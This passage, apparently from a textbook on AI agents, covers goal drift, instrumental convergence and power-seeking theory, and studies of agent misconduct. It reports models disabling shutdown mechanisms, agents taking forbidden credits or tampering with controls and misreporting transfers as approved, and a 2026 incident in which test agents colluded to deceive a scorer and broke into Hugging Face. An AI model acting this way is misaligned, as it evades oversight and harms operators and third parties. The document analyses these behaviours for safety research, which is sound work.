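steps. At 99% reliability per step, this is about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693, so a tenfold cut in errors allows tasks ten times as long. An agent can get the same benefit by correcting its mistakes. If it is 99% reliable but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it too reaches about 693 steps.

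In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to data from METR, which measures how long skilled people take over a set of mostly software tasks and then tests AI agents on them. An agent's **time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the data fairly well. If *h* is the time horizon, the formula is

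chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

where *t* is the length of the task. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of about 19 minutes, and to succeed 99% of the time, to tasks of about 52 seconds.

METR also estimates the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, which gives a simple test of the formula. Two models released later in 2025 fit it badly:

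| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the error rate is constant | 80% horizon that METR estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Both models failed more often on fairly short tasks than a constant error rate would predict from their results on long ones. Ord's formula would therefore overestimate their reliability on short tasks. The horizon estimates are uncertain, though. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. Newer models have since replaced all three.

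A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern even if the error rate is constant within each task. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 99.9% reliable on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 44 steps and to 50% at about 180. The first length is 0.24 times the second, whereas a single constant error rate would make it 0.32 times. The long tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones, so errors appear to become rarer as tasks get longer.

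The arithmetic is still a good warning about agents that can't notice their mistakes, but it is a poor way to infer 99% reliability from a time horizon, because the result depends heavily on the assumption that fails the test.

### Goal drift

Over a long run, an agent can also gradually stop pursuing its objective, which researchers call **goal drift**. The model's weights stay the same, and the change comes from the text that builds up during the run. This differs from goal misgeneralisation, where training produces the wrong goal.

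In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues used a simulated stock-trading job to test whether agents drift from their goals. Each agent received a goal at the start and then came under pressure to pursue competing ones. All the models drifted to some extent, but the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the record got longer. For example, an agent might keep buying one kind of stock because its record contains forty such purchases and only one statement of its goal.

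*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave newer models the same trading job and found them largely resistant to such pressure. But when the researchers started a model from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the model often drifted too. Of the models they tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. When one agent takes over another's work, it may therefore adopt the earlier agent's mistakes, even if it would otherwise have kept to its goal.

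### When the user changes the goal

Sometimes the goal really does change, and the agent has to fit the new instruction into its existing commitments. van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, describe three versions of a household robot called Bobby that get this wrong:

- The first always switches to the newest request. It leaves for beer, turns back to clean the house, is sent to clear snow off a car, and finishes nothing.
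- The second keeps its commitments but starts each one as late as possible. An open bridge delays it, and it reaches the shop just after closing time.
- The third makes a schedule but can't rearrange it. It agrees to a three-hour clean at noon and so misses its two o'clock shopping trip.

Their remedy is to store each intended action and its time alongside the robot's beliefs, and to require that the robot could carry out all the intended actions together. If Bobby plans to cook for friends and learns that they aren't coming, Bobby drops the intention to cook and any other intentions that depended on it.

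A consistent schedule can still be unacceptable. In another example, Bobby intends to buy food and later cleaning equipment, but has money for only one. If robbing a bank in between is the only way to afford both, the two intentions are consistent, and together they imply the robbery. A designer would need to rule out the robbery separately, for example with a hard constraint.

When a goal changes, the agent also has to decide which finished work to keep. If the medicine has to go to ward 7 instead of ward 4, the robot should keep the medicine it has collected and replace only the route. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, studies this choice for agents that use software tools. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, then filtered the list by location and then by rating. If the user adds "also check the reviews", the results of all three steps are still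 useful. If the user says "I'd rather be near the airport", the results of the location filter are out of date, and so are those of the rating filter, because it worked on the wrong list of hotels.

An agent that examines each result separately can easily miss this, since nobody changed the rating requirement. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based only on a step's own requirement and whether the user changed it can always both avoid outdated results and minimize cost. For the rating filter, those two inputs are the same whether or not the location changed.

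In the proposed solution, a language model identifies what kind of change the user has made, and ordinary software traces which earlier results depended on it. Chowdhury tested this on 1,080 simulated changes to travel plans. Starting again was always correct but repeated work unnecessarily, while carrying on with the old plan always answered the wrong request. Keeping every earlier result gave a wrong answer in a third of cases. Choosing perfectly which results to keep saved 43% compared with starting again. GPT-4o achieved 44% of that saving when it judged the results one at a time, and 90% on a sample of reworded requests when it only had to identify the kind of change.

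The advantage isn't universal. In another environment, where a change replaced one requirement in a checklist, judging each item separately achieved 98.5% of the possible saving, though it kept one outdated result. The tests also used older models and invented requests, and real users may be vaguer about what they have changed.

A smaller experiment with GPT-5 suggests that the old conversation can itself hinder the agent. When the agent kept both its unfinished work and the full record of messages, it passed 11% of 120 tasks, no better than when it started again. When it kept the work but replaced the record with a short account of what was done and what remained, it passed 52%. The old record may have led the model back towards the abandoned goal, much as in goal drift, or it may have been too long to use well.

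The approach depends on an accurate record of which result relied on which requirement, and it assumes the agent can safely discard work it no longer needs. The agent can discard a list of hotels, but if it has already paid for a room, changing the plan won't get the money back.

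## Do planning agents tend to seek resources and resist shutdown?

The hospital robot's operators may want to shut it down, perhaps to repair it or because it is doing something wrong. A robot that isn't running can't deliver medicine, clean sheets or blood samples. An agent that compares the results of its options therefore seems to have a reason to keep running, whatever its job is.

Stephen Omohundro made this argument about AI systems in general in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a more careful form in 2012. Bostrom's version, the **instrumental convergence thesis**, holds that certain instrumental subgoals would improve an agent's chances for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates:

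- staying in operation
- keeping its present goal, since an agent with a new goal will stop working towards the old one
- acquiring resources such as money, energy and computing power
- gathering information and improving its own reasoning
- keeping its options open

Many writers group these together as "power-seeking", because each one increases an agent's ability to influence what happens.

### Why comparing consequences matters

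Suppose technicians stop the hospital robot in the north corridor on one trip in five, and a stopped robot earns no more points. With the earlier scores of −1 per move and +10 for a delivery, going north is now worth −1 + 0.8 × 9 = 6.2 points on average, while going south is still worth 7.

A planner whose world model includes the technicians takes the southern detour on its first trip, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on. It would take the same detour if it were carrying clean sheets. The detour lowers its score by one point, so the planner takes it only if the chance of being stopped is above about 11%. A large enough penalty would outweigh the benefit of staying on.

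The rule-based robot keeps going north, however often the technicians stop it. The Q-learner also goes north at first, but after enough interrupted trips, its value for north drops below 7 and it takes the south corridor, as the planner did. Its table doesn't represent technicians or switches, so if the technicians move to the south corridor, it will keep driving past them until its values change again. The planner can change its route as soon as it receives information about the move.

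The argument therefore applies directly to agents that compare consequences, and only if three conditions hold. The agent's world model must include the possibility that people will stop it, its objective must give a lower score when they do, and it must be able to change the odds of being stopped. Designs meant to permit shutdown, covered in a later section, try to remove one of these conditions. An agent can also learn similar behaviour as a habit, without comparing consequences, but only where training happened to reward it.

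### Turner and colleagues' theorem

The robot's detour is only one example, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the claim that most goals favour staying on, for a simplified setting.

In a simple example, an agent can either shut down or enter a hallway and then choose room A, B or C, where it stays forever. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. Shutdown and the three rooms each get a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore best for three quarters of reward functions, and with 99 rooms it would be best for 99% of them.

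This result depends on the agent looking ahead. An agent that cares only about its next state would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for the hallway. If the hallway's reward came from the same distribution, each reward would be higher half the time.

The theorem applies to any reward function, without assuming that rewards are random, and compares the ways its values can be rearranged among the states. For example, if shutdown has a reward of 4 and the three rooms have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, those numbers can be arranged in 24 ways. The highest reward is on shutdown in 6 of them and on a room in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, at least as many arrangements favour a larger set of end states as favour a smaller one, provided the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller.

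Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so staying on gives it more possible end states if at least two others are reachable. In the game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost goes straight to "game over", while one who avoids it can still reach thousands of different end states. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most are nothing like the game's own score.

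Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state:

Power(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward an agent could collect from state *s*, and R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The average is over possible reward functions, and the first factor keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of ½, because the agent can get only that state's reward, which averages ½. The hallway has a power of ¾, the average of the highest of three such rewards.

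The result about shutdown rests on strong assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one.
- The agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function.
- Only long-run average reward counts, so rewards and costs along the way make no difference.
- Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.
- "Most" reward functions means most arrangements of the rewards, counting each arrangement equally.

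Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some arrangements are much more likely than others. They only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and covers agents whose decisions range from optimal to random, including ones that learn from their environment.

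### From useful to dangerous

Power-seeking is central to a well-known argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets it out in six premises, with 2070 as the date by which they would come true:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that plan.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
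3. Aligned agents, whose goals are acceptable to people, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost its power entirely.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that instrumental convergence can't support the argument's third and fourth premises as its defenders suppose, because they conflate three claims. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The strongest, which the argument needs, is that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

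Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many personal goals. It doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, a 30-point penalty normally kept the hospital robot out of the faster emergency passage.

Thorstad also raises three objections to the use of Turner and colleagues' theorem. The first is that it supports the wrong premise. The theorem gives a reason to expect an agent that is already trying to disempower people to resist shutdown, but the argument first needs a reason to expect an agent to try to disempower people. An agent that wants to save whales can also keep its options open.

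In the second objection, designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten end states and staying outside leads to the three rooms, then in the small case entering Dreamland is optimal for 10/13 of reward functions, or 77%. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, this is an easy way to make agents safe. A defender will probably reply that a clever agent would see that all ten states are much the same. But then the number of end states is a poor guide to what an agent will prefer, and the original argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown relied on that number too.

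The third objection is that the ways an agent's rewards could be rearranged are little evidence of how it will behave. Suppose someone rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn this person into a robber, but an ordinary upbringing could not easily have produced the swapped ratings. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad thinks training will likewise make some goals far more likely than others.

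The last two objections are convincing reasons not to treat the theorem's result as a probability. "Three quarters of reward functions" doesn't mean a 75% chance that a real agent will resist shutdown. The objections do less to weaken the underlying observation that staying on helps with many goals, because that observation doesn't depend on counting reward functions.

Thorstad argues less convincingly that language models understand human values too well to become dangerously misaligned. Part of the evidence is a conversation in which GPT-4o, told to imagine that it was a superintelligence curing cancer as fast as possible, refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. That shows it understood the moral problem, but understanding doesn't guarantee good behaviour, as the o3 checkpoint showed when it knowingly broke its promise.

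### Replies to the sceptics

Tarsney's paper is partly a response to an earlier version of this critique, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but drops Turner and colleagues' assumption that rewards add up step by step. In Tarsney's simplest definition, an agent has more power in one situation than in another if it could bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could in the other, and others too.

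Under that definition, the case for staying on doesn't depend on how many reward functions favour it. A running agent can usually do nothing, with roughly the same result as shutting down, but it can also do other things. Whatever its goal, its best option while running is therefore at least as good as shutting down, and for some goals it is better. This is an idealisation, as Tarsney says, because doing nothing and shutting down may have different effects. For example, if technicians need a robot off so that they can repair it, standing still won't let them do that. The argument also assumes that staying on has no drawbacks, but resisting the technicians may have some.

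When options involve trade-offs, Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two options:

- **Rule one out:** the agent eliminates one outcome, and the other three are equally likely.
- **Boost one:** the agent raises one outcome's probability to ½, and the other three have a probability of ⅙ each.

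An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers to rule that one out, which guarantees a good result. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to boost it, because that outcome then has a chance of ½ instead of ⅓. Neither option is more powerful for both agents, so an observer has to know something about their goals to predict their choices.

The prediction is firmer when an agent could gain almost complete control, meaning that it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such control would be attractive to an agent with almost any goal, unless the agent already expected a very good result or would have to sacrifice a lot to gain control. Tarsney concedes that the thesis may predict very little in a world with many competing agents, where even the strongest is far from complete control.

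In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith similarly concedes that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on assuming that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an agent faces a much more complicated choice. Suppose it rates a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one, in which people catch it and shut it down, at 0. If it rates cooperating at 90, trying to take over makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90%, but if it rates cooperating at 10, a chance above 10% is enough. A superintelligent system that was almost certain to succeed would pass either threshold. But an agent whose goals include people's welfare might rate even a successful takeover at −100, and then no chance of success would be high enough.

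This answers Thorstad only in part. It explains how an agent could go from wanting some power to wanting all of it without a special craving for control, because a modest preference for power is enough if takeover is easy and safe. But it doesn't show that trained agents will have goals that give so little weight to human disempowerment, and Tarsney doesn't claim that it does.

Few people in the debate deny that staying switched on would help an agent achieve most goals. They mainly disagree about which goals training produces, how much weight agents will give to the harm they cause, and whether they will have a good chance of success. Another open question is when one agent's power must come at the expense of others. Tarsney gives the example of a group ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each person has complete power over the order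 without taking any from the others. This is no longer true once they want different toppings and stop deferring.

### Do language models resist shutdown?

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave language models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, and in some conditions they did so at high rates.

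Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued that these models had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that nothing made it clear which came first. When they specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter's team later reported that some models still interfered when explicitly told not to, though how often depended heavily on the wording. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, conclude from this exchange that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to the prompt can explain much of the behaviour.

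The clarification is good evidence against a survival instinct, since a model that valued staying on for its own sake should have kept resisting. It is weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning. If a model disables the shutdown because it thinks finishing the maths problems is its top priority, it is treating survival as a means to an end, as Omohundro predicted. A model could also have picked up the behaviour from stories about machines that refuse to switch off, without reasoning about consequences. These experiments can't easily separate the two explanations.

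### Prohibited shortcuts in realistic work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their benchmark to distinguish between such explanations. They gave agents ordinary-looking office and computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The prompt described the job but did not mention the shortcut, which the agents could find in the files and tools available to them.

| Job | Shortcut |
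|---|---|
| Get a ledger audit to pass | Move funds into a restricted reserve |
| Cover a shortfall in a cloud-computing budget | Take another team's credits without approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use a privileged account assigned to someone else |
| Roll out new software during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a model's training run from a cost cut-off | Disable the cut-off |
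| Finish an analysis before its virtual machine closes | Tamper with the shutdown controls |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

Only some of these are classic cases of resource acquisition or shutdown resistance. The others are related shortcuts that the researchers included for comparison. They ran each job in eight conditions with ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Fixed checks on the state of the files and services recorded whether an agent had used the shortcut, so the main result didn't depend on interpreting the agent's reasoning.

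The agents used a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. This total includes two runs that the researchers added by hand after reading the records. The condition made a large difference:

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Critical task | 4 |
| Critical task with existential stakes | 3 |
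| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Describing the task as critical left the rate unchanged, and adding existential stakes lowered it by half a percentage point. But the official route was open in both conditions, so an agent could finish the task without breaking any rules. Nobody tested high stakes with the route blocked, where the stakes would be more likely to affect the rate.

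In 54 of the 86 cases, the agent did something the rules clearly forbade. In 18 others it had permission, and in the remaining 14 the rules were vague. In 37 of the 54 clear violations, the agent had no permitted way to finish the job. When there was a permitted way, agents used a forbidden shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%.

The best evidence for instrumental reasoning comes from the two conditions with permission. Agents used the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the job and once when it didn't. Permission was the same in both, so ambiguous rules can't explain the difference.

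Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 57 of the 86 cases. They used shortcuts in 17.3% and 16.7% of their runs, respectively, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models together. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never used one. The two Gemini models' combined rate was 14.8 percentage points higher than that of the other eight, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 28.4 points after allowing for the small number of jobs and models. Three of the seven jobs (the cloud budget, the software rollout and the closing virtual machine) produced 73 of the cases.

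Two agents with the same blocked budget responded differently. Each scaled down services and asked for an extension, but was still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later.

Three language models audited the records of the 86 cases, and the audit supported the finding of a task-directed shortcut in 83 of them. In 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document describing the limits before breaking those limits. Two of the other three cases were probably false alarms in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 only read a file, and in the third Gemini 3.1 Pro moved an official file without taking a shortcut. No human checked these classifications systematically.

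Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. One described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". The researchers don't treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three jobs with the most cases, with the official route blocked. Agents used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three simple measures reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding agents to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules, stating the specific limit in the prompt, and providing an approved way to report that the job was blocked. These figures are rough because each condition had only 18 runs, and most of the remaining cases came from Gemini 3 Flash.

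The benchmark is good evidence that some agents will take forbidden resources or tamper with controls when their assigned task requires it, but poor evidence that they seek survival or control in general. The tasks were short, nothing real was at stake, and none of the ten models is among the strongest now. Only 11 runs contained clear signs that a model suspected it was being tested, but a model could suspect this without writing it down. The next section describes trouble that agents have caused outside tests.

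### Does reinforcement learning produce these tendencies?

If staying on or gathering resources helps with many training tasks, reinforcement learning might teach models to do these things generally. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, which belongs to the open model family used in the attempt to replicate the o3 study. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between answers, and then through reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems, such as mathematics and code.

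The researchers gave the model the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark at each of 16 checkpoints. The prompts describe situations that invite deception, shutdown evasion, hacking or self-copying. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer showed such behaviour.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 (25.0%) |
| After comparisons | 29 (38.2%) |
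| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 (46.1%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 (22.4%) |
| Final model | 9 (11.8%) |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise and then a fall, but much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is a single checkpoint between neighbours at 34.2% and 38.2%, and GPT-4o and a second judge agreed least there, on 55.3% of answers. The later fall is more convincing because it continues over several checkpoints and because the judges agreed on 88.2% of the final model's answers. A larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% after the example answers to 22.4% at the end.

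This is evidence against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking, but only weak evidence against the instrumental convergence thesis, because extra resources or avoiding shutdown wouldn't help a model solve a maths problem. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, where an interruption can lose the reward, would be a better test. The study also measured what the model wrote about imaginary situations, not what it did with tools. It cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it answers. If later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, unfinished answers may explain some of the fall.

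### Power-seeking without planning

An agent might also seek power without working out that power is useful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. A hospital might reward a robot for keeping its battery full, because a charged robot can make more deliveries. If that reward is too large, the robot will spend the day at the charger. The key-collecting mouse also treated a means as an end, even though its reward covered only the chests.

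Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a version of this problem for language models. Training might produce an AI that wants developers to deploy it, regardless of the reward it gets. The goal is simple and would fit many training tasks, and the AI wouldn't need a long chain of reasoning from another goal to arrive at it. Such an AI could resist replacement even when its assigned task gave it no reason to.

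Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue doesn't rule this out, because here training has made the agent pursue the thing directly. Habits of this kind may be harder to remove than a planner's detour. A planner will use the north corridor again once it learns that the technicians have gone home, but a robot that values a full battery for its own sake will keep charging after the deliveries are finished. On the other hand, an agent that acts from habit without planning is less likely to find a way round a new obstacle.

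*Instrumental Choices* includes a small test for such habits. In the condition where the shortcut was permitted but useless, an agent that valued extra credits or hidden notes for their own sake would still have had a reason to take them. The agents did not use the shortcut in 209 of the 210 runs.

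## Harm caused by reactive, adaptive and goal-driven agents

An agent in *Instrumental Choices* took another team's cloud credits, but nobody lost anything because the credits existed only in a test. Outside tests, a reactive program has helped crash a market, and goal-driven agents have broken into companies' systems. The best-known case involving an adaptive agent is a simulation, but there are signs of the same problem at real petrol stations. For each case, it helps to ask what selected the agent's actions, how those actions led to harm, and what would have prevented it.

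### A selling program in the 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. The main indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6%, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, identified a single selling program as the trigger.

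At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against further losses. The price of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The fund's program fed orders to the market at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader had other options, such as selling the contracts in one block or managing the sale personally.

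This program was a reactive agent whose main input was the trading volume over the last minute. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in that minute, it sold 900. It had no world model, so it couldn't predict how its own sales would affect the price.

The harm arose because high trading volume doesn't always mean many willing buyers. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs typically hold contracts very briefly, bought some of what the fund was selling and soon began trading contracts back and forth with each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program counted all these trades as volume, so it sold faster. If market volume had stayed at 10,000 contracts a minute, the order would have taken 83 minutes. It took about 20, which implies an average volume of roughly 42,000 a minute. Posner notes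 in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* that a sale of that size would usually take five hours.

At 2:45 pm an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. By then buyers had withdrawn from many individual shares, and a few sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

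A price limit would probably have prevented the program's part in this. If the fund had added a rule to stop when the price was 1% below its starting level, the program would still have been reactive, but it would have stopped selling early in the decline. The remedies that followed were also reactive. Under a trial scheme, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% or more within five minutes.

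Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some traders doubt the regulators' explanation. The exchange, CME, pointed out that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that the program sold more than half of the order while prices were rising. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to fraud and to "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. US authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash. The selling program was probably one cause among several, but a program that sells faster in a panic, regardless of price, is dangerous whether or not it started this crash.

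### Pricing agents that learned to keep prices high

Anyone who read the selling program's rule could have seen that it had no price limit. Learned behaviour is harder to check in advance because it isn't written in the program's code. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Emilio Calvano and colleagues, 2020) showed this with Q-learning, the method the adaptive hospital robot used.

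The simulation had two firms selling similar products that each cost 1 to make. In each round, a separate Q-learner for each firm picked one of 15 prices. Its state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so its table had 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 values. Its reward was its own firm's profit. The Q-learners couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

With ordinary competition, each firm would charge 1.47 and earn 0.22 per round. If the two acted as a single monopolist, they would charge 1.92 and earn 0.34 each. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between these two points:

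Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means full monopoly. Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs reached a Δ between 0.7 and 0.9.

High prices last only if a firm loses by undercutting its rival. To test this, the researchers took two programs that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for one round. The other cut its own price in the next round, and both then raised their prices back to the old level over several rounds. Against a rival that charges the monopoly price, the best cut raises a firm's profit from 0.34 to 0.41 for one round. Just one round of ordinary competition afterwards costs it about 0.11, more than the 0.07 it gained.

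This stops working if the programs give little weight to the future. With a discount of γ = 0.35, even permanent competition afterwards costs only 0.35/0.65 × 0.11, or about 0.06, so the cut is worth making. In the simulation, Δ fell from more than 0.8 at γ = 0.95 to 0.16 at γ = 0.35.

The two pricing programs each chose prices using a stored table of values. Each had learned by trial and error that lowering its price after a rival's cut, then raising it again, led to higher profits. Neither could look ahead, so neither predicted that a price war would discourage its rival. Customers lost money from this pricing, and neither program's reward counted those losses.

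The simulation doesn't show that such programs are raising prices in shops. With one typical setting, learning took 850,000 rounds on average, which would be more than 2,300 years for a firm that changed its prices daily. A firm would therefore have to train its program in a simulated market and hope that its real rivals behaved like the simulated ones. The effect weakened with more firms, as Δ fell to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues examined how the algorithm works in 2022 and concluded there was no immediate reason for alarm.

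Stephanie Assad and colleagues found some evidence in a real market by studying German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations that adopted it raised their margins by 9% on average, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted it. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices, and they couldn't see what method the software used.

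Preventing this harm is difficult because competition law mostly targets agreements, and these programs never made one. Hiding past prices from the programs would stop them punishing a price cut, but Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning firms can learn to hold back production, which also keeps prices up, without any means of punishing each other. A more promising check is to repeat Calvano and colleagues' experiment on a trained program before a firm uses it, by forcing a price cut and watching the response.

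### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program using one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way would not count. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that in about 30–40% of the tasks, the flag can't be obtained through the specified vulnerability. This mistake is hard to detect when writing the tasks.

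From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, some with enough budget to run for days. They were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model", and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

One agent spent hours on its task and correctly concluded that it was impossible. It noticed that other agents were running at the same time and left a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

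The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, because as far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had got the flag, so they spent days trying to deceive that scorer. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, some to alter the records of their own actions, and others to interfere with the scoring. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active.

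The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. On 11 July, one agent found a way in, and hundreds of others left their work to join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part, and about 700 did in total. They reached several private database records and private code repositories. They found little of use for deceiving the scorer, and the agent that had handed out so many assignments appeared to stop pursuing the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped simultaneously, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

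#### The agents' stated reasons

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
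| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent assigned them to it | 25 |
| To reset their target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. They also found that many agents had no clear plan for how the attack would help, beyond looking for something interesting.

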